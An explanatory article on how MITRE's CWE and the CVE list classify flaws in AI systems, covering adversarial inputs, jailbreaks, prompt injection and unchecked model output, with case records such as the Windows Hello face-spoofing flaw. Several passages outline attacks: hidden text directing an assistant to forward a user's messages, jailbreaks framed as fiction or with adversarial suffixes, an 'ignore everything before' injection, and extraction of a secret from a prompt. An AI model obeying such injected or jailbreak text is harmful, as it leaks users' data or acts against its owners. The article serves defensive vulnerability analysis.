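# Weaknesses and reportable vulnerabilities in adversarial inputs and generative AI output

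## What a weakness is, what a vulnerability is, and who names them

Computer security relies on two public lists of flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) covers types of mistake that people make when they design, write or set up software and hardware, such as leaving a password in the source code. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) covers particular flaws in particular products, such as an error in certain versions of a web server. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, started both lists and still maintains them. Each entry has a number, which vendors, security staff and governments use to make sure they are talking about the same flaw.

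The arrangement suits ordinary software, where a programmer makes a familiar kind of mistake, someone reports it, and the vendor issues a patch. It suits machine learning less well. Researchers can make many image classifiers misread a picture by altering it slightly, and the fault seems to lie in how people train classifiers in general, so there is no obvious vendor to report it to and no patch to expect. Products that use text generators raise a more familiar problem, because a developer may pass a model's output to another program without checking it. Both kinds of mistake now have entries in CWE. It is much harder to say whether a given example of either also belongs on the CVE list, and the first difficulty is how the terms are defined.

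### Two definitions that overlap

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". The definition does not refer to an attacker or a specific product. A program can contain a weakness for years without anyone being able to exploit it.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means the attacker can read data they should not see, change something they should not touch, or stop the system from working. The definition also includes any "set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone break a security policy, whether the policy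 is stated or only implied. This part of the definition comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes security advisories, and appears verbatim in *Vulnerability*, a page of the team's guidance on handling flaws.

The first half of the definition requires a product, a weakness in it and a harm, while the second requires only a policy and some way of breaking it. The semicolon between them leaves open whether a flaw has to satisfy both. Besides software defects, CERT/CC lists configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment as causes of vulnerabilities. By this account, a product can become vulnerable while its code stays the same.

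Much then depends on what "policy" means. A security policy is the set of rules about what a system must not allow, and MITRE notes that it is generally implicit in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. Nobody needs to write down the rule for a login page, but it is less clear what the rule would be for a model that labels photographs, since everyone expects it to get some wrong.

People who work with these terms every day also blur them. The definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that CERT/CC reproduces all start by calling a vulnerability a weakness. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, describes each CWE entry as a type of *vulnerability* in its glossary page *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, found MITRE "a bit inconsistent"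 about weakness and judged the term roughly equivalent to what CERT/CC means by vulnerability. In their reading, the CWE specification does not settle whether code counts as a weakness if it matches the description of one but no input can ever reach it.

A weakness is a type of mistake or condition that any number of products may share. A vulnerability exists when a particular product has one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit.

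### From a type of mistake to one machine

A buffer overflow illustrates the levels. A program reserves a fixed amount of memory, say space for 64 characters, and copies its input there without checking the length. Anything past the 64th character overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker who controls the input can use this to crash the program, and sometimes to take it over.

At the broadest level, the mistake is a CWE entry. MITRE lists the classic form as CWE-120 and has related entries such as CWE-787, for writing outside the intended area of memory. According to MITRE's *New to CWE*, each entry must include a description of the mistake, the stage at which people tend to introduce it, its usual consequences, ways to prevent or limit it, and examples in code. MITRE collects this information, according to *About CWE*, so that developers can learn the common weaknesses and remove them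 before a product ships, when doing so is cheapest.

A vulnerability, one level below a weakness, is a flaw in a named product. For example, TensorFlow, Google's software library for machine learning, had a buffer overflow that is recorded in the CVE list as CVE-2018-10055. This identifier, called a CVE ID, consists of the year and a serial number. The flaw has nothing to do with learning, and the same kind of overflow could occur in a video player. Spring and colleagues cite it as an example of a coding error in a machine-learning library that existing practice handles well.

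The two lists refer to each other. A CVE record must state the type or cause of the flaw and should do so with a CWE number, a step called mapping. A CWE entry has a section of observed examples, which are publicly reported vulnerabilities, typically CVE records.

The most specific level is the installation, one deployed copy of the vulnerable product. A company that runs an affected version of TensorFlow on forty servers has forty installations of the same vulnerability to update. It usually finds them with a scanner, which identifies the version on each machine and checks whether that version is affected. Installations get no public number, so the company tracks each one itself by pairing the machine's name with the CVE ID.

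The word "instance" is ambiguous here, and "class" is even more so. Spring and colleagues use "instance" for the deployed copy, while the CVE Program uses it in its definition for the appearance of a weakness in a product, which is one level higher. Calling the deployed copy an "installation" avoids the clash. In CWE, "class" is a level of abstraction. The most general weaknesses are the pillars, such as Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682). Below them come Class weaknesses, such as Uncontrolled Resource Consumption (CWE-400), then the more concrete Base weaknesses, and finally Variants, which belong to a certain type of product, often one language or technology. In machine learning, a class is one of the labels that a classifier can assign. So a class-wide flaw, meaning a flaw that every system of some kind shares, need not be a Class weakness in CWE.

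### How abstract the flawed thing is

Spring and colleagues set out a second scale, which concerns the thing that has the flaw. It has four levels.

The most concrete is *configuration*. In their example, nothing is wrong with Linux itself, but a careless administrator has let every user write to the directory that holds the system's basic programs. The next is *implementation*, the code that a vendor distributes. The TensorFlow overflow belongs here, as do most of the vulnerabilities people talk about.

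The *protocol*, an agreed way for devices to exchange information, is a level above the code. If the protocol is faulty, every product that follows it faithfully is faulty too. For example, the Bluetooth specification allowed an attacker to make two devices agree on an encryption key short enough to guess (CVE-2019-9506).

The top level is the *algorithm*. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of any file, and software long relied on no two files having the same one. Researchers learned to construct pairs of files with matching fingerprints, so a harmful file could be accepted in place of a harmless one. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2004-2761, and the CVE Program's rules cite it as a case in which advances in computing power turned something acceptable into a vulnerability.

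This scale is independent of the one that runs from CWE entry to installation. Spring and colleagues call the two scales "orthogonal", which is easiest to see by following each level of abstraction from the type of mistake down to a single machine.

| Where the flaw lies | Type of mistake | In a named product | One installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Permissions that are too loose | A vendor ships a product with insecure default settings | The Linux machine with the writable system directory |
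| Implementation | Buffer overflow | CVE-2018-10055 in TensorFlow | A server running an affected version |
| Protocol | Encryption keys that are too short | CVE-2019-9506 in Bluetooth | A headset that accepts such a key |
| Algorithm | Weak fingerprinting procedure | CVE-2004-2761 in MD5 | A website whose certificate still depends on MD5 |

Every cell has something in it, but CVE IDs are concentrated in the implementation row. A single administrator's mistake with file permissions does not normally get a CVE ID, and flaws in algorithms have become rare. Spring and colleagues thought the last algorithm flaw that traditional computing had to deal with was probably the practical attack on MD5 in 2008. They add that the order of the top two levels is partly due to the history of networking, and that the CVE rules would treat both a protocol and a cryptographic algorithm as products.

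Saying that a flaw is in the algorithm and saying that it is a weakness are therefore separate claims, on different scales. MD5, for example, is a flawed algorithm with a CVE ID. A machine-learning algorithm, the mathematical procedure that produces a trained model from data, might or might not deserve the same treatment, but deciding that takes an argument about machine learning, not just the fact that it is an algorithm.

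### Who keeps the lists

MITRE publishes CWE, which it says it updates three or four times a year with help from a community of companies, agencies and researchers. It is also the secretariat of the CVE Program, which runs the CVE list. As secretariat, it maintains the program's infrastructure, and it also heads one of the program's two hierarchies of member organisations.

A board sets the CVE Program's direction. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) heads the other hierarchy and funds the program as its sponsor. The funding contract nearly lapsed in 2025 (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). The CVE list took in about 1,500 vulnerabilities in 1999, its first year, and held about 140,000 by August 2020. In 2026 the program published more than 67,000 new ones by mid-September, a rise that Starks attributes partly to artificial intelligence.

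No single office could process that many, so the program delegates the work to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised to assign CVE IDs and publish the records within a scope agreed in advance. Many CNAs are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. Others are open-source projects, national response teams, security researchers or firms that pay rewards for bug reports. There were about 120 CNAs in 2020. By May 2026 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted 510 from 42 countries. Within the program's assignment rules, CNAs have a good deal of discretion over what counts as a vulnerability, so two of them can reasonably disagree about similar reports.

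CERT/CC is also a CNA, but it publishes its own advisories too, called vulnerability notes and numbered with the prefix VU#. A note often covers a single CVE ID, though it may cover several, and some notes describe problems outside the CVE list. CERT/CC can therefore warn the public about a flaw without first deciding whether it qualifies for a CVE ID. It has done so at least once for machine learning, in a note on classifiers that listed no CVE ID.

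CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon that works on software engineering and cybersecurity. All four contributors to the 2020 paper worked at the SEI, two of them in CERT/CC, so they were writing about a system that their colleagues help to operate.

### Attacks through a model's input

Three kinds of attack come up again and again when people ask whether an AI system has a vulnerability.

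An adversarial input is one altered or built to make a model misread it. The standard example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which a self-driving car's vision system mistakes for another sign. An attacker can sometimes find such an input without seeing inside the model, by sending it inputs, observing the outputs and adjusting.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text in a language model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of the system's owner or user. The text may be in a web page or email that an AI assistant later reads, such as a line telling it to forward the user's messages to a stranger. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

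A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, a user might wrap a request for a dangerous recipe in fiction or spread it over several innocent-looking questions. The user of a jailbreak usually wants the forbidden answer, whereas the victim of a prompt injection is often a user who doesn't know it is happening.

The adversarial input is the oldest of the three in the research literature. It was also the first to get a CWE entry, CWE-1039. In 2020, Spring and colleagues could find no other CWE entry on attacks against machine learning.

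## The weakness entry for adversarial inputs

MITRE published CWE-1039 in March 2018, four years after Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. The entry covers products that use an automated mechanism "such as machine learning" to recognise complex inputs, like images or audio, but do not "properly detect or handle" inputs that someone has modified or constructed so that the mechanism recognises the wrong thing.

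This definition is broader than the entry's name, *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*. A perturbation is a small change to an existing input, such as a few stickers on a sign, but the definition also covers inputs built from scratch. The mechanism does not have to be a trained model. The whole product has to handle bad inputs, and it usually includes much more than the model, such as a camera, a login screen and rules for what happens when the model is unsure.

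### A Class with nothing below it

CWE-1039 is a Class, which normally has Base weaknesses beneath it. MITRE prefers people to file vulnerabilities under Base weaknesses, and its *News & Events* (2026) mentions overly broad choices among common mapping errors. CWE-1039 has no Base weaknesses, so one entry has to cover a doctored road sign, a song with a hidden voice command and a chatbot persuaded to give a forbidden answer. MITRE suggests that the software security community may not have done enough research on weaknesses in classification.

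Because of this gap, the entry's mapping status is "allowed with review". Anyone filing a vulnerability under CWE-1039 should first look for the original mistake behind it and check whether another entry describes that mistake better. If none does, CWE-1039 is acceptable. In February 2024, MITRE instead told people to look through the entry's children for a closer match, although the entry had none.

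The entry has two parents, both pillars. Protection Mechanism Failure (CWE-693) covers defences that are missing or do not work, and Incorrect Comparison (CWE-697) covers products that compare two things incorrectly where security depends on the result. A face login fits under both. A car that reads road signs fits less well, because reading a sign is not a defence, and a classifier computes a score for each possible label and picks the highest rather than literally comparing the picture with a stored sign.

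MITRE also has doubts about the placement, and suggests in a note in the entry that the weakness might belong beside Incorrect Type Conversion (CWE-704), which covers programs that treat one type of data as another, such as a number as a memory address. The two are similar because in both cases the software mistakes an input for something it isn't. But a program can check data types against a programming language's exact rules, while nobody has an exact rule for what makes a picture a picture of a stop sign, which is why people use machine learning for that job.

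### Revisions from 2018 to 2026

MITRE hardly changed the entry for seven years. Its change log up to 2024 lists new references, adjusted relationships, mapping advice and, in July 2024, a new platform tag for AI and machine learning. The February 2024 text of MITRE's *CWE-1039* was short, offered no mitigations and did not mention chatbots. The only consequence it listed was that an attacker could get past a protection mechanism. MITRE wrote that the weakness "can be introduced into the automated algorithm itself" and that too little training data may let attackers craft inputs that the mechanism misclassifies.

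In April 2025, with CWE version 4.17, MITRE rewrote almost everything in the entry except the one-sentence definition. It changed the name from *Automated Recognition Mechanism with Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations*, which described a defective kind of mechanism, to the present one, which describes a failure to do something. It added two consequences, disruption of the service and leakage of information about the training data. To inadequate training data as a cause, it added a lack of testing and developers' failure to check inputs before the model receives them. It also added chatbots and "automated cyber defense" to the list of affected technologies.

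The rewrite also added seven mitigations, some of which change the model. Adversarial training puts adversarial inputs into the training data so that the model learns to handle them. Pruning removes the parts of the model that contribute least to the task, and other kinds of hardening make its answers less sensitive to small changes in the input. A developer can also combine several models, so that an attacker has to fool more than one.

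The remaining measures do not change the model. The product can clean or transform inputs before the model receives them. MITRE lists defensive distillation among these input measures, though it is a way of training a model. The product can also hand a decision to a person, or to simpler backup software, when the model's confidence is unusually high or low. It can return less detailed results, so that an attacker learns less from each probe. MITRE uses cautious phrases like "can help" and "consider", and does not claim that any measure removes the weakness.

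In version 4.20 of CWE, released in April 2026, MITRE added a view for AI products and gave CWE-1039 its first example from the CVE list. It also placed the entry in *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category for weaknesses "uniquely applicable" to such technology. That placement fits poorly with CWE-1039's definition, which names machine learning only as an example of the mechanisms it covers.

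The current version of CWE is 5.0, which MITRE released on 28 October 2026 alongside version 4.21, for tools that still read the older data format. Much of the work on 5.0 went into the format, and 1,179 of the list's 1,477 entries had major changes. In CWE-1039, MITRE removed the extended description, moved parts of it to other fields and added two examples from research. In one, attackers slightly alter an image of a stop sign so that a classifier labels it a yield sign, and the other concerns jailbreaks.

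In the extended description, since removed, MITRE wrote that attackers may be able to craft malicious inputs if developers have not trained the mechanism on enough data or tested it adequately. A reader could easily conclude that enough data and testing would prevent the attack. The part of the entry on how the weakness arises still lists inadequate or inappropriate training data and a lack of testing as causes.

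### What "properly" can mean

Proper handling has an exact meaning for a buffer overflow. The program must check the length of the input before copying it, and a reviewer can confirm by reading the code that the check has removed the weakness. Adversarial inputs have no equivalent fix. The known defences make attacks harder or less frequent, but none rules them out. If the definition is read strictly, then, every product with an image classifier permanently has CWE-1039, and the word "properly" adds nothing.

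There is a good case that this makes CWE the wrong place for it. MITRE intends the list to help developers prevent weaknesses, and the standard parts of an entry, such as the stage at which people introduce the mistake, assume that somebody could have done better. In its mapping advice for CWE-1039, MITRE tells people to look for the "original mistake". If every product of a certain kind has a weakness whatever its developers do, a tool that reports the weakness will report all of them, and the developers will learn nothing about their own product that they did not know when they chose the technology. On this view, the susceptibility of classifiers belongs in a machine learning textbook or in a warning about what not to use them for.

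The opposing case starts from MITRE's definition of a weakness, a *condition* that could contribute to vulnerabilities and need not be anyone's fault. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (September 2026) similarly describes the list's subject as recurring "mistakes and conditions". The list also has a precedent in CWE-242, Use of Inherently Dangerous Function. The usual example is `gets`, a C function that reads a line of input with no limit on its length. The danger is a fixed property of the function, so nobody can call it safely on input they do not control, and the mistake is using it.

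If the same reasoning applies to classifiers, the list can include an unavoidable property as long as developers can avoid relying on it. But the analogy is limited, because a C programmer can replace `gets` with a safer function that does the same work, while a team that needs a car to read road signs cannot replace its classifier with one that nobody can fool. MITRE also describes CWE-1039 as "the result of choices made during optimization", and such a choice can be either a reasonable trade-off or an error.

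CWE-1039 makes most sense as a description of the whole product rather than the model inside it. Suppose a bank recognises callers by voice, greets them by name and then asks for a PIN before it moves any money. A good imitation may fool the voice recogniser, but the bank has handled the input properly because nothing important depended on the recogniser alone. If the voice alone authorises the transfer, the product has the weakness. Several of MITRE's mitigations, such as the fallback to a person, fit this reading because they limit what a fooled model can do. The entry can therefore describe a mistake that developers can avoid, even though they cannot eliminate the model's susceptibility.

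This does not settle the cases where a product depends entirely on recognition. A malware scanner that relies on one classifier has no equivalent of a PIN to fall back on, and neither does a car that detects stop signs only by camera. In these cases "properly" can only mean something like "as well as one could reasonably expect", and MITRE sets no such standard. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about the same product, and because any standard would shift as defences improve, one reviewer could reach different answers in different years.

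### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The April 2025 rewrite of MITRE's *CWE-1039* introduced a confusion between jailbreaking and prompt injection that lasted eighteen months. In the extended description, which was still in the April 2026 text, MITRE describes an attacker who writes elaborate prompts to "jailbreak" a chatbot and get past its safety or privacy mechanisms, and adds that these are "better known as prompt injection attacks".

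Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks, which matters to anyone fixing them. A jailbreak is mostly a matter for the company that trained the model, while the damage from a prompt injection depends heavily on the application around the model, especially what data it can reach and what actions it can take. Prompt injection also has its own entry, which GCVE's *CWE-1427* reproduces, so the wording of CWE-1039 led people to the wrong entry.

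It is doubtful whether jailbreaks belong under CWE-1039. The definition requires the mechanism to detect a "different, incorrect concept", and it is not obvious that a chatbot detects concepts. But a model that refuses harmful requests must somehow distinguish them from harmless ones, and some jailbreaks look very much like attacks on that ability. MITRE's new example comes from work by Andy Zou and colleagues, who added strings of text to the end of harmful questions and got answers. A human reader would still recognize the harmful question, just as they would still recognize the stop sign under its stickers. A second group later used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to find strings that worked more often.

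Other jailbreaks are harder to describe as the model mistaking one thing for another. When a user puts a request for a dangerous recipe inside a short story, the model may represent the request accurately and answer it anyway. In that case, the fault lies in how it responds.

In October 2026, MITRE removed the sentence that equated prompt injection with jailbreaks, and the new example refers only to jailbreaks. The entry now mentions prompt injection only among the consequences, as a way to expose features of the training data. That description is still odd, because attackers typically use prompt injection to get the system's instructions or a user's private data.

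### Three records in eight years

The CVE list contains very few records under this entry. GCVE, a public European database of vulnerabilities, showed six in its *CWE-1039* in July 2026, but only three are CVE records. The other three are copies of the same flaws from GitHub's database of advisories. A second database, cve.yack.one, lists three in its *CWE-1039*. By comparison, the whole CVE list grows by tens of thousands of records a year.

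The oldest of the three, CVE-2023-20071, is a flaw in how Snort handles FTP, an old file-transfer protocol. Snort inspects network traffic for attacks, and Cisco builds it into several of its security products. An attacker could use the flaw to send crafted traffic that passed the inspection and delivered something malicious. Cisco found the flaw itself, published it in November 2023 and knew of no attacks that used it.

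The Cisco flaw has little to do with adversarial input in the usual sense. Cisco attributes it to the FTP module and mentions no trained model that misclassified anything. Still, the mapping fits a literal reading of CWE-1039's definition, because Snort automatically sorts inputs into harmful and harmless, and someone could construct an input that it misclassifies. In November 2023 the entry did not yet have its AI tag or its place in a category for weaknesses unique to AI. If MITRE intends the entry to cover only weaknesses unique to AI, the Cisco record no longer belongs under it, and MITRE should narrow the definition to match.

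CVE-2025-3578 is a flaw in AiDex, an application with a chatbot. Before AiDex's developers fixed it in version 1.7, a malicious user could send the chatbot manipulated messages and get it to list other people's credentials, or to create and change user accounts. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published the CVE record on 15 April 2025 and scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The score is based on an attacker with no account, although the description refers to an authenticated user.

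The hostile input is a prompt injection, in which the model does what the text asks although the system's owner would not want it to. The record contains no evidence that the model mistook the message for something else. The language model is part of the problem, but the more serious mistake seems to be that a chatbot open to ordinary users could reach credentials and user accounts, since a model that never misread a message could still have carried out the request. INCIBE filed the record twelve days after MITRE had rewritten CWE-1039 to include chatbots and prompt injection, and used the entry's new name. Choosing CWE-1039 was probably a fair reading of the entry as it then stood.

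Only one of the three records involves a recognition system and an input that fools it. None describes the kind of attack that led to the entry, a small alteration to a picture or sound that a person would hardly notice. This doesn't mean such attacks are rare. The organisation that assigns the CVE ID usually chooses the CWE entry as well, and many successful attacks on classifiers appear in research papers without anyone requesting a CVE ID.

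### Windows Hello

Windows Hello, the sign-in system in Microsoft's Windows, can unlock a computer when a camera recognises the owner's face. On 8 April 2025 Microsoft published a flaw in Windows Hello as CVE-2025-26644. Microsoft itself mapped the flaw to CWE-1039, as recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2025-26644*.

This vulnerability fits each part of the definition. The product is Windows, and the record lists eleven affected editions and the build that fixes each, such as 26100.3775 for Windows 11 version 24H2. The automated mechanism is face recognition, and an attacker puts something in front of the camera that it wrongly recognizes as the owner's face. The security policy is clear even if unwritten, because a face login is meant to let in only the owner.

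Microsoft rated the severity 5.1 out of 10, or medium. The attack is difficult and the attacker has to be at the computer. Microsoft scored the harm to integrity as high and the harm to confidentiality as none, which is surprising for a flaw that could let someone into another person's account. When the record appeared, Microsoft knew of no attacks, according to the copy of its advisory at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

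The record contains very little about the attack. Its one-sentence description is the old name of CWE-1039 with "in Windows Hello" and a mention of spoofing added. Heise's German news report *Windows* called the wording clumsy and noted that Microsoft did not explain how an attacker could impersonate someone. The advisory credits Hu Bowen and Wang Kuo, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, whose own publication is more informative.

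*Red Bleed* (Hu, Wang, Chang and a colleague, 2025) describes an attack on face recognition systems that use near-infrared light, which is invisible to the human eye, as commercial systems typically do. People had generally considered these systems safe from an attacker who plays a video of the owner's face, because no ordinary screen could readily show a video that worked under near-infrared. Hu and colleagues demonstrated a way to play such a video against systems without advanced protection from fakes. The paper and the CVE record share names and a subject, so this is very probably the attack behind the record.

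Specialists call this a presentation attack, meaning that the attacker shows the sensor a fake, such as a photograph, a mask or a video. Unlike putting stickers on a stop sign, it doesn't require perturbing anything. The recogniser may be right about whose face it is looking at and wrong only in accepting it as a living person in front of the computer. CWE-1039 covers the attack because its definition includes constructed inputs, though the entry's name suggests otherwise. In MITRE's example from the CVE list, which is evidently this record, adversarial perturbations cause a machine-learning model to accept the input. That may be an independent analysis, or it may just repeat Microsoft's wording, which in turn repeats MITRE's.

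Even with that reservation, Windows Hello is the best match of the three. Microsoft (2025) explained that, after the April 2025 update, face sign-in requires a colour camera to see a visible face, so a fake that passes the infrared check must also pass this second one. The update note mentions no change to the recognition model, and the fix does not depend on a model that nobody can fool. Heise reported that, with this change, users can no longer unlock their computers by face in the dark.

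## The weakness entry for unvalidated generative AI output

In CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, MITRE asks for a separate check around the model, like the one Microsoft added to Windows Hello. The entry covers products that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. MITRE defines the weakness as using a generative component "whose behaviors and outputs cannot be directly controlled" and doing too little to check that the outputs fit the intended security, content or privacy policy.

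Unlike CWE-1039, where the fault could lie in the training data, the model or the product around it, CWE-1426 places the fault in the product that relies on the model's output. MITRE assumes that the model is unpredictable. For example, the weakness occurs when a program runs a destructive command from a language model without checking it, not when the model writes the command.

MITRE attributes the mistake to developers who rely on input filters and alignment but overestimate how well they work. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its maker intends. A developer who has read that a model refuses harmful requests may see little reason to check its output.

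Three of MITRE's four mitigations do not change the model. Developers can run the generative component with few privileges, so that a bad output does little damage. They can use separate software, often called a guardrail, to monitor and moderate the outputs. They can also use "semantic comparators", which identify items that look different but have similar meanings. The fourth mitigation is to train the model on a good variety of examples, which is an odd suggestion in an entry about components that nobody can directly control. Many companies also build on a model that somebody else trained.

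How well a check can work depends on the policy it enforces. Some policies are exact, such as a rule that the output must be a whole number or must name one of five permitted tools, and a few lines of code can enforce them every time. A content policy such as "give no medical advice" cannot be stated exactly, and the guardrail that enforces it is often another model, which an attacker may be able to fool too. For policies like this, the entry's phrase "insufficiently validates" is about as vague as "properly" is in CWE-1039. The entry is clearest when the output goes to another program, because developers can usually state exactly what that program should accept.

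### From a prompt to a running script

Suppose a company sells a help-desk program that other firms install on their websites. When a customer types a question, the program sends it to a language model and inserts the reply directly into the page's HTML, the code a browser uses to build the page. Nobody notices a problem as long as the replies are ordinary sentences.

An attacker then opens a conversation and asks the model for an HTML image tag with a broken address and a short script that runs if the image fails to load. The model supplies it, as it might for any web developer, and the help-desk program saves the conversation. When an employee later opens the conversation to review it, the employee's browser treats the reply as part of the page, fails to load the image and runs the script. The script acts with the employee's login, so it can copy customer records or send messages in the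 employee's name.

This is cross-site scripting (XSS), one of the oldest flaws on the web, which CWE has long covered as CWE-79. The example needs the employee because an attacker who could run the script only in their own browser would gain nothing. An attacker could also reach a victim through, for example, a link to a shared conversation or text hidden in a web page that the victim asks the model to summarise.

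The weakness is the unchecked output, CWE-1426, which leads to CWE-79. The vulnerable product is the help-desk program, in every version that builds the page this way. Its vendor must apply a well-known fix. Before the program puts a reply into the page, it must encode characters that have a special meaning in HTML, for example by turning `<` into `&lt;`. The browser then displays the attacker's code as text instead of running it. If replies need bold type or links, the program can allow a short list of harmless tags and remove all others.

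OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, recommends the same encoding in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It also recommends a strict Content Security Policy, a setting that restricts which scripts a browser will run on a website's pages. This gives some protection if a programmer forgets the encoding somewhere.

Trying to stop the model from writing such code would be the wrong repair, because the same image tag is a correct answer to a student who asks how these attacks work. Whether the text is harmful depends on where the program puts it, which the model's developer does not control. Once the vendor encodes the output, an attacker can still get the model to write the script, but the script does no harm. Encoding removes the weakness completely, which no known defence does for a classifier that misreads altered images.

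MITRE's only example from the CVE list is CVE-2024-3402, a flaw in a graphical interface for ChatGPT. The program checked what users typed but not what the model returned. Checking the input gives little protection here because an attacker can describe the script in plain English and have the model write the code.

### Why MITRE discourages use of the entry

MITRE advises against filing real vulnerabilities under CWE-1426 because the entry may change substantially and people often misinterpret it. Its mapping status is "discouraged", which is stricter than the "allowed with review" status of CWE-1039, but organisations can still choose CWE-1426.

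The entry may change because MITRE published it quickly. Members of the CWE AI Working Group wrote it in June and July 2024, and the leaders of CWE and of the group decided it would be more useful to release it in version 4.15 and add to it later.

CWE-1426 covers only the validation of output, but an analyst may misapply it whenever a model produces something bad, especially through prompt injection. MITRE describes prompt injection as an attack that works against many weaknesses. An analyst who files every prompt injection under CWE-1426 would record how the attacker got in and leave out what the developer did wrong.

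MITRE therefore asks analysts to look for the root cause and suggests three older entries. CWE-77, Command Injection, is for most prompt injections, in which an attacker adds instructions to the model's input or output. CWE-94, Code Injection, is for products that feed the output directly into something that runs code. CWE-116, Improper Encoding or Escaping of Output, is for products that should have encoded the output, so it describes the cause of the help-desk flaw.

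This advice is based on a comparison with second-order SQL injection. In an ordinary SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a web form. The program pastes the fragment into a query, and the database runs it. In a second-order attack, the program handles the form correctly and stores the fragment, for example as a username. Later, another part of the program reads the username back, trusts it because it came from the company's own database, and pastes it into a query, which the database then runs.

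An existing type of weakness already describes this, and the repair is still a parameterised query, which keeps the data separate from the command wherever the data came from. MITRE observes that many vulnerabilities attributed to prompt injection have the same structure. The hostile text reaches the vulnerable component through a model instead of directly from the attacker, and the developer trusts it because it seems to come from inside the product.

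The comparison with SQL injection is good but imperfect. A database returns text that someone stored, whereas a model composes new text, so the attacker's message need not contain any code for a filter to catch. A model can also produce a harmful string when nobody intended it to. Both differences favour checking the output where the product uses it, as a parameterised query does. The remedies for SQL injection offer little help if an attack never reaches another program, as when hidden text in an email leads an assistant to give its user false information.

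In April 2026, MITRE added a view for AI products, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. MITRE notes there that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities come down to weaknesses found in most kinds of software. It also considers the mixing of instructions and data in language models less fundamental for CWE than AI researchers do, because most entries describe insecure behaviour whether it comes from code, configuration or data. The view puts CWE-1426 in two categories, one for weaknesses unique to AI and one for general weaknesses that often appear in products without AI. These descriptions contradict each other, since a product without generative AI cannot fail to validate generative AI output. Still, the double listing is reasonable because the entry describes an old mistake with a new source of untrusted text.

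MITRE's list of differences between versions 4.20 and 5.0 includes changes to two of the entry's notes and an added statement of which aspects of the weakness the entry focuses on, but no changes to its definition or mapping advice. More than two years after MITRE published CWE-1426 as a first draft to build on, its mapping status is still "discouraged".

The advice in CWE-1426 to map most prompt injections to CWE-77 is also out of date. In November 2024, four months after CWE-1426 appeared, MITRE added CWE-1427 specifically for prompts that let an attacker's text pass as instructions. CWE-1427 is a Base weakness under CWE-77, and MITRE allows people to map vulnerabilities to it. An analyst who follows the older advice literally will therefore make the sort of overly broad choice that MITRE warns against elsewhere.

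### Prompts, settings and output

CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, concerns the input to a large language model (LLM) rather than its output. A product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the developer's instructions from the user's text. MITRE illustrates it with a small program that takes the numbers of two CWE entries and asks a chatbot to explain the difference. An attacker enters a valid number followed by an instruction to ignore everything before it and write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. The chatbot explains the two entries and then adds the poem.

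This program encodes the chatbot's reply before displaying it, so it doesn't have the help-desk flaw and no script would run, but it is still open to prompt injection. Fixing one flaw doesn't fix the other, so the help-desk program could have a carefully built prompt and still display an unencoded reply.

MITRE suggests fixing the parrot program by rejecting any input that is not "CWE-" followed by digits. That works because the program needs only a very narrow kind of input. A general assistant has to accept free text, and nobody has an equally exact rule for which sentences are instructions. MITRE's second example is an assistant whose prompt contains a secret code, which a user can obtain by asking. MITRE proposes adding an instruction not to reveal the code, which it says significantly reduces the risk. It also gives better advice, to keep the secret out of the prompt, since a model may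 return anything it receives.

MITRE also limits what belongs under CWE-1427. The root cause may be a different weakness if the instructions arrive through a third party's document that the product should not have trusted, or if the attack is a jailbreak. The entry still lists "prompt injection" as an alternate term, with a note that people also use the phrase for attacks on other weaknesses.

CWE-1434, *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters*, covers the settings used to run a model. The best-known is temperature, which controls how random each choice of the next word is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely words more often. MITRE says the weakness exists when a product's settings produce "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". It does not say which rate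 is acceptable, and admits that nobody can work out the best temperature before testing. The description also mentions learning rates and training that fails to converge, which have nothing to do with the settings of a finished model.

LLM05:2025 is an item on OWASP's 2025 list of the main risks for applications that use language models, not a CWE entry. It covers output that a product passes to other components without enough validation or cleaning, and its examples include shell commands, database queries, file paths and email templates. OWASP tells developers to treat the model "as any other user", perhaps the clearest short statement of the idea behind MITRE's CWE-1426. LLM05 is slightly narrower than CWE-1426, which also covers output to human readers that breaks a content policy.

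| Entry | The mistake | Typical repair | Use for CVE records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1426 | The product does not check what the model returns | Encode, restrict or inspect the output before using it | Discouraged |
| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts in which outside text can pass as instructions | Restrict the input, and keep secrets out of the prompt | Allowed |
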